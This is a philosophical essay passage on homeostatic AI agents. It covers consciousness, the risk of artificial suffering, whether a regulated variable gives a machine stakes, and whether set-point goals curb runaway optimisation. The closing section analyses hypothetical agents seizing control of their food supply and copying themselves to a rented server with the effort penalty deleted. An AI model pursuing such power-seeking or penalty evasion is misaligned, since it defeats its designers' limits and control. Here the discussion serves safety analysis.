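Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, disagrees. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which depends instead on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the present course but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. One can move a program from one computer to another, but a brain has no clear division between program and machine. Neurons have to keep themselves alive while they signal. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* explains Seth's point that some neurons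 interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism.

A silicone skin that closes its own cuts has no metabolism, so its softness alone would not satisfy Seth. Man and Damasio also cite work on machines moved by living muscle cells and on gels that contain living cells. These hybrids are closer to what Seth has in mind, although a few living cells in a robot's leg would not make the whole robot alive.

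*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes functionalism as the view that consciousness depends on a system's functional or computational properties, not on the material that realizes them. Functionalists therefore hold that neither softness nor life matters in itself. The philosopher David Chalmers has given a well-known argument for this view. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person still says that coffee smells good and that a burn hurts. It is hard to believe that these experiences would slowly fade without the person noticing.

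Seth's best reply is that no chip could do exactly the same job as a neuron. If that job includes producing its own parts and managing its own energy, a perfect replacement would have to do both, and would be close to being alive. The functionalist can answer that a programmer could simulate the metabolism too. Critics of functionalism respond that a simulated hurricane makes nobody wet. The discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* includes the standard response that a simulated calculator really does add.

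Much of the dispute is over whether feeling depends only on how a system is organized or also on its physical makeup. If organization is enough, as it is for addition, a homeostatic agent with the right organization could feel in a simulator, and the soft body would be useful only for training it. If physical makeup also matters, as it does for wetness, even a perfect simulation of a hungry animal would feel nothing. Watching the machine behave would not settle the question, since both views imply the same behaviour.

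Seth also faces the difficulty of saying which features of life matter. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of an imaginary robot that runs on solar power, finds cracks in its shell, replaces defective parts, and rejects fake parts that would ruin it. He sees no obstacle in principle to building it with standard tools and suggests that it would meet a minimal definition of a self-maintaining system. If that robot counts as alive in the relevant sense, engineers could build a machine that meets Seth's requirement. Otherwise, Seth needs to name a feature the robot lacks and explain why feeling depends on that feature.

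*Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can draw convincing limits around what could be conscious. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth leaves room for consciousness in AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". He therefore need not reject every version of Man and Damasio's project, though he would reject one that only put a soft covering on a digital homeostatic agent.

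### The risk of artificial suffering

If Man and Damasio succeeded, their robots could presumably feel bad as well as good. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that people might create suffering without recognizing it and then copy it on an enormous scale.

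Metzinger sets out four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and have states that are bad from its own point of view. It must also be unable to recognize the model as a model, so that it experiences those bad states as its own condition. The soft robots that Man and Damasio describe would model their own bodies and treat some bodily states as worse than others. Man and Damasio also propose using these robots to investigate consciousness, which puts the project within the scope of the moratorium. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) is equally explicit about its aim of finding out how to turn a "what" into a "who" to whom its own condition matters.

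Training makes the problem larger, because reinforcement learning agents learn largely by failing. In the nutrition study, a simulated animal that had not yet learned to feed could starve about 45 times in a single round of training, and there were 500 rounds. Few people think these animals suffered, but a designer who used the same kind of training on a robot meant to feel its injuries would knowingly expose it to many of them.

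Man and colleagues criticize earlier simulations because the designer's program culled the weaker agents, "a fact that was not appreciated by the simulated agents themselves". The agents' inability to appreciate this is also the best reason to think that those simulations harmed nobody, and it would not apply to an agent that could appreciate what was happening to it.

One answer to Metzinger is that regulation need not involve suffering. Damasio's theory supports this, since he holds that bacteria and plants regulate themselves without feeling anything. The human body also adjusts its blood calcium without the person noticing. So an engineer can build a robot that protects its battery and heals its skin without trying to make it feel, and a ban on all homeostatic agents would be far too broad. But Metzinger's objection still applies to Man and Damasio's proposal, because they want the regulation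 to work through something like feeling.

Another answer is to give the robot only positive feelings, so that damage would lower its comfort without causing distress, but making every reward positive would not achieve this. If an agent cannot end its episode, adding 10 to every reward leaves its best policy unchanged, even if every reward then becomes positive. If negative rewards made an agent suffer, a programmer could end its suffering by adding a constant, without necessarily changing its behaviour. The sign of a reward therefore does not prove that an agent feels comfort or pain.

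The proposal for comfort alone also faces a difficulty within Damasio's theory. Singer and Damasio say a feeling grows stronger as the disturbance grows, and its unpleasantness motivates the animal to correct the problem. A slight loss of comfort might not make a robot move away from a fire. If the designer made the loss steep enough to do so, it might be hard to distinguish from pain.

A moratorium would also have drawbacks, because research on artificial feeling might help doctors recognize consciousness in patients who cannot speak and help settle which animals can suffer. Solms accepts some of the danger and still wants to build his agent. He says that if it appeared to be conscious, he would switch it off, remove its battery and let others discuss what to do next.

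One precaution would be to let the robot make its mistakes in a digital simulator and then move the trained controller into a soft body. If Damasio or Seth is right, this would prevent nearly all of the suffering, because an ordinary computer has neither the commingled nerves nor the metabolism that feeling needs. A functionalist could not rely on this precaution, because a simulated robot with the right organization could suffer in the simulator, where most of the failures would happen.

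## Whether a regulated variable gives a machine something at stake

A system has stakes only if it can gain or lose something itself, apart from what its designer or user gains or loses. When the thermostat in a baker's oven fails, the baker loses a batch of bread, but few people would say that the oven loses anything, even though its temperature went wrong. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio look for conditions under which machines might care about what they do, which seems to require having stakes. Having stakes may not require feeling, since a bacterium may have something to lose by starving even though it probably feels nothing.

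The argument that homeostatic agents have stakes is short:

1. An organism has something at stake because it must regulate itself to continue.
2. A homeostatic agent must regulate itself to continue.
3. So a homeostatic agent has something at stake.

A mouse continues by staying alive, but for most simulated agents, continuing only means that the program goes on to the next time step. In the continuous-time simulation by Laurencon and colleagues, both resource levels fell below zero and the agent carried on because the program had no rule to stop it. Other simulations have such a rule, but a programmer could remove it by deleting a line or two. No comparable change would let a mouse survive a body temperature of 60 °C.

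### What an organism has to lose

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas traced what organisms have at stake to their metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by keeping the matter it has, an animal lasts only as long as it keeps replacing its matter, so it depends on food, water and air. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas argued that need comes from this dependence. A machine is still a machine when it is switched off, but an animal dies when its metabolism stops for good.

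Jonas used this idea against cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had explained purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo fits their account because it senses where the ship is and steers to reduce the error in its course. In his reply, which Froese and Ziemke (2009) revisit in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Jonas asked whether the torpedo was a whole with an identity of its own, which could be "the bearer of purpose, the subject of action, and the maker of decisions". He thought it was not. The torpedo serves the purpose of the crew that fired it, and hitting the ship destroys it.

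A homeostatic agent is a harder case for Jonas's objection than a torpedo, because the agent's movements restore an internal level that runs down. A robot that drives to its charger, for example, gets the energy it needs to drive again. The objection therefore doesn't automatically apply, and one has to ask whether the robot needs charging to exist or only to act.

Philosophers of biology have since tried to specify more exactly what kind of dependence matters. In 2009, Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed an organizational account, on which a part has a function if it helps maintain an organization that in turn maintains the part. A heart, for example, pumps blood to the organs that keep it alive. This gives a basis for saying that a heart *ought* to pump, because a heart that stops undermines the conditions for its own existence. Barandiaran and Moreno similarly trace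 the origin of such norms to a basic metabolic organization.

A candle flame seems to qualify too, because its heat vaporizes the wax that feeds it. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno exclude it by requiring different parts that make different contributions, which a flame lacks. A robot's battery gauge doesn't qualify either, because the robot powers it but neither builds nor repairs it. The gauge helps keep the robot charged, and the charge keeps the gauge working. If the battery goes flat, the gauge stops working but remains intact.

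Alternatively, the norms may exist only in the way people describe organisms. Kant held that people have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, while Hegel thought the purposes were real. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) recommend Hegel's position to proponents of the enactive approach, a school in cognitive science that traces mind to the self-maintenance of living bodies. If Kant was right, "the bacterium needs sugar" may be only a useful way of speaking. The argument for machines would then lose its first premise, at least for simple organisms.

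The premise that stakes come from self-maintenance has problems even for humans. A ventilator regulates the oxygen of a patient in intensive care, but the patient has no less at stake. Jonas could answer that the patient's cells still regulate themselves. But people also have stakes in things that don't threaten their existence, such as a toothache or what will happen to their children after they die. So self-maintenance is at most one source of stakes.

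Some philosophers hold that only something that feels can have anything at stake, and they would deny that a bacterium does, however hard it works to stay alive. The argument that self-regulating machines have something at stake depends on self-regulation being enough without feeling. It is difficult to refute these philosophers with examples, because the organisms that nobody doubts have something at stake, such as humans and dogs, both regulate themselves and feel.

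### Whose variables they are

Ashby chose the homeostat's essential variables, the angles of its magnets, and set their limits. When a magnet swung past its limit, the wiring changed, but the homeostat stayed intact. Di Paolo objected that such variables are essential only because the designer declared them so.

Di Paolo's own models face the same objection. In 2000 he simulated light-seeking robots whose artificial neurons changed their connections whenever their activity left a permitted range. After he swapped the left and right visual sensors, the robots at first moved the wrong way, but they could recover as the connections changed. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) returns to models of this kind. These models adapt to a disturbance that their designer didn't prepare them for, but the designer chose the neurons' permitted range, and the only consequence for a neuron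 that stays outside it is further change to its connections.

In 2005 Di Paolo tried to explain what would make a limit the system's own. He started from autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced for a network of processes that produces its own components. The standard example is a living cell, whose limits are its own because the network stops producing itself beyond them.

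By itself, autopoiesis only distinguishes a living cell from a dead one. Suppose a cell dies when its sugar falls to 2 units. Two cells have 5 units each, and one is gaining a unit a minute while the other is losing one. Both are still producing themselves, so by this standard they are doing equally well. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, the capacity to respond to a trend towards the limit before reaching it. An adaptive cell that is losing sugar can act in the three minutes before it would die. With adaptivity, one living state can be worse for the cell than another.

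A trained homeostatic agent has something very like adaptivity, since it changes its behaviour as its energy falls, often well before the limit. But it lacks the self-producing network that would make that limit its own. Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the metabolism. A controller is therefore not defective because it leaves the chemistry to other parts, much as nervous systems do, but a robot has no metabolism for its controller to be decoupled from.

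Froese and Ziemke turn these two ideas into requirements for AI. They call the first *constitutive autonomy*, meaning that the system's own processes generate and sustain its identity, and they keep Di Paolo's term, *adaptivity*, for the second. They consider both necessary for an agent to have a perspective from which anything is significant, but not sufficient for human-like understanding.

Froese and Ziemke also reject two simpler accounts of how a machine could have its own concerns. Stan Franklin wrote that every autonomous agent, whether a human or a thermostat, has a single concern, which is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke reply that an observer can describe a thermostat as pursuing a goal even though the goal came from its designer. Domenico Parisi gave a robot two inputs that stood for hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that these inputs influence what the robot does,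 but they consider it a metaphor to say that the robot desires to drink. In their view, a designed value system only makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated.

This criticism applies directly to homeostatic reinforcement learning, whose agents receive inputs of this sort. Part of the criticism is that an input's name is no evidence of a motive, since the robot would behave exactly as before if an engineer renamed its thirst input "input 7". But people would also be just as hungry if a doctor renamed the hormone ghrelin. Renaming shows only that labels don't create motives, and leaves open whether the underlying signal is a motive. Froese and Ziemke therefore need constitutive autonomy to distinguish the robot from the person.

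That requirement is demanding, though less so than the alternative Froese and Ziemke discuss. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a program would need a model of a body very much like a human one for things to be significant to it, and concluded that such models had no chance of being built. Froese and Ziemke agree that a sufficiently detailed model is out of reach even for the simplest organism, and add that copying a body in detail wouldn't explain why having one makes things matter. They would rather find the minimum conditions for things to matter and build something simple enough to analyse.

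Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, describe sensitivity to what is relevant as still difficult to engineer. They focus on *sensorimotor autonomy*, a stable pattern of sensing and moving that sustains itself, as a less biological candidate for grounding values and norms. Di Paolo also asks whether habits might be autonomous identities beyond the organism. For example, someone who checks a phone whenever a conversation pauses becomes more likely to check it at the next pause, so acting on the habit sustains it.

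A machine without a metabolism could have a habit that lasts only if it is used, but most of the trained agents in this field don't. Once a researcher freezes a network, its weights preserve its way of walking even if it never walks again. To have such a habit, the network would need connections that strengthen with use and fade without it. Even then, it isn't obvious that the machine would have a stake in keeping the habit, since a habit like smoking can sustain itself while harming the person who has it.

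### Inherited set points and artificial parts

Those who think a machine can have something at stake can reply that organisms didn't choose their set points either. Natural selection fixed the salt concentration inside a bacterium, for example. If a goal has to originate with the system that pursues it, then bacteria have no goals of their own, and arguably hungry humans don't either.

The fact that a designer chose a machine's set point doesn't by itself settle whether the machine has anything at stake. What happens when the set point is wrong seems more important. Suppose a biologist builds a bacterium from scratch and decides how salty its interior should be. If she chooses badly, its enzymes stop working and the cell dies. It would be strange to say that this bacterium has less at stake than a natural one with the same chemistry.

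Yoshida and Man claim that homeostatic parameters are not arbitrary, because the agent's viability and functioning depend on them. In their grid simulation, the energy set point is 0 and the episode ends if energy reaches −1 or 1. If they raised the set point, both limits and the starting energy by 0.5 and trained a new agent, it would face exactly the same problem, whereas a human with a body temperature set point of 45 °C would die. Their claim is true of bodies, and it would be true of a physical robot whose battery fails at a certain voltage, but in the grid simulation the parameters matter only because other lines of the program refer to them.

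The word "internal" can be misleading because, as Yoshida and colleagues warn, the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define. In a typical simulation, the program that moves the food also stores the agent's energy level, updates it and passes it to the network as another input. The energy level is inside the agent's simulated body, but it is as much outside the network as the food is.

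Another reply is that stakes come in degrees, so that a thermostat has very little at stake, a foraging robot somewhat more and a mouse a great deal. This may be right, but the reply has to specify what the degrees measure. If they measure how much of the system would fail when the regulated variable leaves its range, the thermostat has nothing at stake, because it keeps working in a freezing room. If they measure how sophisticated the regulation is, a simulated four-legged animal that balances two nutrients could rank above a bacterium, which would be odd for a theory that began with how bacteria stay alive.

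The most promising reply is that only the variable's role matters, not the material. People with artificial heart valves, for example, have as much to lose as anybody else. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines autonomy in behaviour as a system's homeostatic maintenance of its essential variables by adjusting its own interaction with the environment. It treats this maintenance as decoupled from the metabolic processes that build the body. The definition still requires viability constraints, but it seems to allow for autonomous robots.

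But a variable's role includes more than its influence on decisions. Low blood glucose makes an animal look for food, and it also starves the brain cells that direct the search. An energy counter in a program can influence decisions in the same way while the network runs at full power from a wall socket. So a functionalist can't conclude from that influence alone that the counter does what glucose does. A robot whose computer runs on the battery it regulates would come much closer to reproducing glucose's role, even with no living material.

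*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument. It proposes two conditions for physical embodiment, inspired by the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The agent must be part of its environment, and it must drift towards terminal states unless it acts to prevent this. Neither condition requires living matter. A simulated forager meets the second condition within its simulated world because it drifts towards starvation. But only its body is on the grid, and nothing that happens there can damage the network that controls it unless the programmer adds a rule for this. A robot that carries its own computer and battery can meet both conditions.

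### Measuring what a system needs to know

Most of these proposals are hard to test because they don't include a measurement. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) offer a way to measure something related, which is how much of a system's information about its surroundings helps it keep existing. They call a correlation *semantic*, or meaningful, if the system needs it to maintain itself, whereas ordinary information theory measures only how strongly two things are correlated.

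Kolchinsky and Wolpert considered three existing approaches to defining meaningful information and rejected two. Economists often assign a system a goal, such as making money, and count information as useful if it serves that goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that the information is then meaningful to the scientist who assigned the goal, rather than to the system. Biologists can appeal to evolution instead. A frog snaps at small black spots because this helped its ancestors catch flies, so the spots mean flies. But this approach depends on a system's past, so it doesn't clearly apply to synthetic organisms that never evolved. Kolchinsky and Wolpert built on the third approach, from research on autonomous agents, which counts information as meaningful if an agent uses it to maintain itself. That research had no formal way to measure how much meaningful information a system has.

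Their own method compares what happens to a system with what would have happened if its information had been wrong. The researcher chooses a system, an environment and a period of time. A *viability function* then gives a number for how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

V = Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each state that the system might be in at the end. V is zero if the system is certain to be in one particular state, and it becomes more negative as the possibilities spread out. The idea is that a living thing can only be in a narrow range of states, while its remains could be in a far larger number. The researcher scrambles the correlations between system and environment, calculates V again, and takes the difference:

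value of information = V (actual) − V (scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to have crumbled a year later, so their information has almost no value. A hurricane is more like an organism because it needs a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cold air. But if it were moved to another stretch of warm ocean, it would be much the same an hour later, so its information also has little value. A bird's memories of where it has hidden food for the winter do have value, because in a random forest they would lead it to the wrong places and it would be more likely to die.

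The method also separates meaningful information from the rest. Suppose the bird remembers which of eight trees holds its food, which takes three bits, and which of four clearings had the most flowers, which takes two. Scrambling its memory of the clearings doesn't affect its survival, but losing any information about the trees does. Three of the bird's five bits are therefore meaningful, and its "semantic efficiency" is 3/5. Information can also have negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, and would do better if its sense of direction were scrambled.

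The test makes Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines measurable. If a steel robot loses the location of its charger, a week later its battery will be flat but it will be as solid as before, so that information, like the rock's, has little value. A bacterium that can't find sugar eventually breaks down into loose molecules, so information about where sugar is has more value. The score depends on whether a system needs the information to stay intact over the period measured, whatever the system is made of. A robot that needed power to keep out corrosion would score higher than the steel one, and over one second the bacterium would score about as low as the rock.

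In simulated agents, useful information can get a negative value. Suppose that foragers that know where the food is all survive, and their energy is equally likely to be at any of 64 levels. Then V, the negative entropy, is −6. Suppose also that scrambling their knowledge makes half of them starve, while the survivors stay evenly spread across the 64 levels. If the program puts every dead forager into the same state, V rises to −4. The value of the information is −6 − (−4) = −2, so knowing where the food is counts as harmful. This happens because negative entropy works as a measure of life when dead bodies decay in many different ways, but the simulated foragers have only one way to be dead.

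A researcher could avoid this by using the probability of being alive as the viability function. The same knowledge would then be worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other viability functions, but with this one the researcher has decided which states count as existing, much as Ashby decided how far a magnet could swing. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the system's boundary. If the system is the computer that runs the simulation, information about the food is worth nothing, because the computer lasts just as long if every forager starves. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss choosing the boundary and timescale that maximize meaningful information, which might allow a program to find agents automatically.

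A high score would show that information helps a system persist, but it wouldn't prove that the system has stakes. That would require a separate argument that persisting is good *for* the system. Information can matter to a system even when acting on it makes the system less likely to persist. For example, few things could matter more to a parent than hearing their child inside a burning house, but running in lowers the parent's chance of survival.

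### Training and running

"The agent" can refer to several things, and some are much better candidates for having stakes than others. During training, a program adjusts a network's weights so that the network earns more reward. Afterwards, the researcher usually freezes the weights. The network still receives its energy reading and searches for food, but the reward no longer affects what it does. The nutrition team and Yoshida both tested frozen networks, so deleting the reward formula before the tests would not have changed the agents' behavior.

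Training on reward produced a network that eats when its energy is low. Whether the network also represents reward and aims at it is an empirical question, and the formula alone isn't enough to answer it. It is therefore misleading to say that a trained forager eats in order to get reward.

The training algorithm is a poor candidate for having something at stake. It adjusts the network to increase reward, but a bad episode doesn't leave the algorithm worse off, because the next update runs just as well whether or not the forager starved. Being changed after low reward doesn't give the network something to lose either, since the algorithm also changes it after high reward, and the network doesn't need to keep its old weights to go on working.

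Starvation does not change a frozen network's weights, and the researcher can reuse them in the next episode. This weakens the case that the network has something at stake, even though it does the regulating. The same weights may also control a hundred simulated bodies at once, some starving and some well fed. In this respect they resemble the genome of a species more than an individual animal.

The remaining candidate is a single run, which consists of one simulated body, its energy level, its position and the contents of its network's memory. The run ends when the forager starves. In Yoshida's task with moving food, the network's memory of where it last found food is lost too. If anything in a simulation has something to lose, it is probably the run, although starvation ends the run only because of a rule that the programmer could delete.

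A mouse learns while it regulates itself, and its memories are in the same body that can starve. Some artificial agents come closer to this than others. Dulberg's agents learned while their internal levels were falling, though they could not starve. The image-classifying network by Man, Damasio and Neven regulated its own learning rate, so its internal state affected how well it could learn.

On the evolutionary account of meaning that Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject, a frozen network's response to low energy can have a function. Training kept the response because it had raised reward, much as natural selection kept the frog's response to black spots. By analogy, the response has the function of restoring energy. On the organisational account, it lacks that function because finding food does nothing to maintain the network's weights. But even if the evolutionary account is right, something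 can have a function without having anything at stake. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it is the animal that has something to lose if the heart stops.

### Six systems compared

The table compares six systems using the same questions. The self-repairing robot can mend some of its own damage with materials it carries.

| System | What fixed the set point? | What fails past the limit? | Does this harm the regulator? | Does it make its own parts? | Can someone reset or copy it? |
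|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The user | The room gets too cold or too hot | No | No | Yes, both |
| Simulated forager | The programmer | A rule ends the episode | No, the weights stay the same | No | Yes, both, exactly |
| Robot with a battery | The engineer, within the battery's limits | The motors and computer lose power | It stops, and usually works again after charging | No | The program yes, the body only by repair or rebuilding |
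| Robot whose controller degrades with its battery | The engineer, within the battery's limits | Control gets worse, then power fails | Yes, at least until someone recharges it | No | The program yes, the body only by repair or rebuilding |
| Self-repairing robot | The engineer, within the limits of the materials | Damage builds up until repair stops | Yes, if the damage reaches the controller or the repair system | It mends some and makes few or none | The program yes, the body only in part |
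| Bacterium | Natural selection, within the limits of chemistry | The cell's reactions fail and it breaks down | Yes, the regulator is part of the same chemistry | Yes, nearly all of them | It copies itself, but nobody can restore a dead one |

These systems differ least in the origin of their set points, since none of them chose its own. The simulated forager and the robot with a battery differ more in why they stop. The forager stops because of a rule about its energy level, while the robot stops because it has no energy. The second premise of the original argument is therefore true of the robot if "continue" means "keep working", but still false if it means "exist".

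Recharging a robot that has run flat usually restores it, so running flat is more like sleep than death. But discharging a lithium-ion battery too deeply can permanently reduce its capacity, so a robot that often runs flat may have less energy for finding its charger next time. This mild vulnerability comes from the battery's chemistry rather than from programming.

The robot whose controller degrades is vulnerable in a more obvious way, but the cause of the degradation matters. Many phones slow their processors to save power when the battery is low, which makes them worse at nearly everything. If a robot did the same, its declining performance would be part of successful regulation. A robot whose performance falls because low voltage is corrupting its controller's memory is a better parallel to a starving animal. The two robots could have identical performance curves, so a researcher would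 have to look at the mechanism to tell them apart.

Self-repair brings a machine closer to the organisational account, but usually only slightly. The 2025 artificial muscle that melts its own punctures shut can't make new plastic. Schwitzgebel's imaginary solar-powered robot can replace its defective parts only when suitable ones are available. Defenders of the robot can point out that organisms also depend on ready-made components. Humans, for example, must get vitamin C and nine of the amino acids in their proteins from food because they can't make them. Fitting a spare part is very different from digesting a meal, but the difference looks like one of degree. If making its own parts gives a system something at stake, some machines could have a little at stake without being fully alive.

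The fact that a machine can be copied does not settle whether it has anything at stake. In good conditions the bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, so a cell may have millions of nearly identical relatives. If a bacterium can lose anything by dying, it loses it whether or not the others survive. Being able to pause does not settle the question either, because some living things can pause too. Laboratories routinely freeze and revive bacteria, and some tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and recover when they get wet. So Jonas's contrast between idle machines and dead animals is less sharp than he made it.

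Resetting is more damaging to the case for stakes, because it can undo the loss. Suppose an engineer saves a robot's memory every midnight and can always supply an identical body. If the robot breaks down at a random time of day, it loses about 12 hours of learning on average. A human with the same kind of backup would still have a good deal at stake, including the lost hours and any pain before the body failed. But a forager with frozen weights and no memory learns nothing between resets, and each reset returns it to its set point. If it starves, the researcher can restore everything about it except the episode itself.

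## Whether goals with a set point prevent runaway optimisation

Many warnings about advanced AI concern an agent that never has enough of something. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns everything it can reach into them, including things people need. A homeostatic agent has a bounded goal, because overshooting a set point lowers its reward. Some safety researchers hope that this would prevent runaway behaviour. Their hope depends only on the goal being bounded, not on whether the agent has anything at stake.

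### Enough and too much

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, has argued for bounded goals and built tests for them. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes homeostatic rewards as inverted U's, because the reward rises until the agent has enough and then falls. The table compares two rewards for an agent that makes paperclips: a linear reward of one point per paperclip, and an inverted-U reward equal to minus the squared difference between the number of paperclips and a target of 100.

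| Paperclips | Linear reward | Inverted-U reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10,000 |
| 90 | 90 | −100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 110 | −100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −810,000 |

With the linear reward, the agent always gains from another paperclip, but with the inverted U it does best at 100. If it has made 110 by mistake, it therefore has a reason to get rid of ten. It would have no such reason under a rule that merely stopped rewarding it for more paperclips after 100.

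Pihlakas also argues that an agent with several goals shouldn't be able to offset thirst with surplus food, since eating doesn't make up for a lack of drink. Squared penalties prevent this because the most that food can contribute to the total is zero. They also favour balance between goals. An agent that is three units short of both food and water scores −18, while one that has all its food but is six units short of water scores −36. If the penalty were the plain shortage, both would score −6.

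The agent can still trade one need against another. If it is one unit short of food and six short of water, letting the food shortage grow to two in order to cut the water shortage to five raises its score from −37 to −29. Pihlakas wants safety objectives to work in much the same way, as "soft" constraints that an agent can violate slightly but that carry a very large penalty for serious violations.

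His eight main benchmarks put these ideas into small grid worlds. In one, the agent reads its own food level and loses points for both hunger and overeating. Others add gold coins that the agent can collect without limit, food that stops regrowing if the agent eats it too quickly, a second agent to share with, or a need for water. Testing uses different layouts from training, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a route.

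These are reasonable tests of moderation, but an agent that eats the right amount on a small grid has had no opportunity to take control of the supply, which is what worries people most about capable agents.

### The price of security

Suppose an agent is at its set point, and a food shortage would reduce its reward by 100. If the chance of a shortage is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 1. By taking control of the food supply, the agent could cut the chance to 0.1 per cent and the expected loss to 0.1, a gain of 0.9. The penalty for overeating doesn't discourage this, because the agent can seize the whole supply without eating any more than before.

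The bounded goal limits how much the agent will give up for security. Even perfect security is worth only 1 point to it, so it would reject any plan that meant losing more than that. If a maximiser earned a point per unit of food and could get a million more units by taking over the supply, it would give up as much as a million points to do so. This difference matters a lot when taking control requires a large sacrifice, but a very capable agent might be able to do it with almost none.

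The limit on what the agent can gain also depends on how far ahead it looks. If the same risk returns every day, removing it is worth 0.9 a day, and the agent's daily discount factor is 0.99, then permanent control is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99), or 90. A squared penalty limits how well the agent can do, because the penalty can't fall below zero, but it has no maximum. A shortage of 10 units gives a penalty of 100, and a shortage of 100 units gives a penalty of 10,000.

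This objection is older than the recent interest in homeostatic agents. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would also meet the satisficer's standard. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips could never be certain it had counted them correctly, so it might keep using resources to check.

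A homeostatic agent is in one way riskier than a satisficer, because a set point bounds its goal without limiting its effort to reach it. Suppose an ordinary plan has a 99.2 per cent chance of success and a takeover has a 99.99 per cent chance. A satisficer that requires 99 per cent could choose either. A homeostatic agent trained by reinforcement learning seeks the highest expected reward, so if the plans are otherwise equal, it should choose the takeover.

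Because a homeostatic agent is averse to risk, it has a reason to control its supply that an agent with a linear reward would lack. Suppose an unreliable supply leaves the agent 10 units above its set point half the time and 10 units below it the other half. With a linear reward, the highs and lows would cancel out. If the penalty is the square of the deviation, it averages 100, and a steady supply with the same average would reduce it to zero.

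A common reply is to penalise the agent for effort. If taking control carries a penalty of 2, a gain of 0.9 doesn't justify it. Pihlakas wants agents to have "laziness", among other traits, because it should help them stop when a task is done and cause fewer side effects.

An agent penalised for effort could copy its program to a rented server, delete the effort penalty from the copy, and leave the copy to guard the food supply day and night. This might take very little work. The designer could close the loophole by making the agent count its copy's actions as its own, and by penalising side effects as well as effort. An objective such as "the supply stays with its owner" would prevent the takeover if the penalty for violating it exceeded 0.9, but the designer has to think of that objective beforehand. Adding more needs, such as water and warmth, wouldn't help, because the agent can take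 over the food supply without disturbing any of them.

Another reply is to give each goal a tolerance band, a range around the target in which deviations carry no penalty. This works well against Bostrom's compulsive counter. Suppose the agent's count of its paperclips has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 2. With a squared penalty and no band, this uncertainty adds 4 to the average penalty, so the agent benefits from counting more accurately. If the band extends 10 paperclips either side of the target and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true number falls outside it is less than one in a million, so the agent gains almost nothing by recounting.

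A band doesn't help with the food shortage, which is far outside any sensible band and still carries a penalty of 100. A short horizon would help more, because an agent that considers only today would value control of the supply at 0.9 instead of 90. But it would also make the agent bad at preparing for tomorrow, and homeostatic reinforcement learning is supposed to help explain such preparation.

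I would expect a set point to prevent the paperclip maximiser's endless appetite, but not its interest in control.

### Adding a task to the needs

Adding a task reward to a homeostatic one can move the level that the agent defends, as Keramati and Gutkin showed in a model of overeating. They wanted to explain why animals and people keep eating foods loaded with fat, sugar or salt after they have had enough. For each helping of such food, they added a constant bonus T to the usual fall in drive:

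r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Here H is the internal level and K is the amount by which a helping raises it. Suppose drive is the squared deviation, K is 1 and T is 4. At the set point, a helping raises the drive from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1 + 4 = 3. One unit above the set point, the drive rises from 1 to 4 and the reward is 1. Two units above, the drive rises from 4 to 9 and the reward is −1, so the agent stops eating. It then defends this higher level, because eating is rewarding again if the level drops by a unit.

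The size of the shift follows from a little algebra. Let x be the agent's distance above its set point. The reward for a helping is

x² − (x + K)² + T = −2Kx − K² + T

If there were no bonus but the set point were higher by a, the reward would be

(x − a)² − (x − a + K)² = −2Kx − K² + 2Ka

The two are equal when a = T/(2K). With T = 4 and K = 1, the agent behaves exactly as if its set point were two units higher. Keramati and Gutkin point out that it also behaves as if it underestimated its internal level by two units. Someone who only watched it eat couldn't tell whether it was getting a bonus or misreading its internal level.

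In one simulation, agents that began 50 units below the set point settled at it when they had normal food. Agents given tasty food with the same nutritional content ate more and settled above it. When both foods were available, the agents preferred the tasty one and again settled above the set point.

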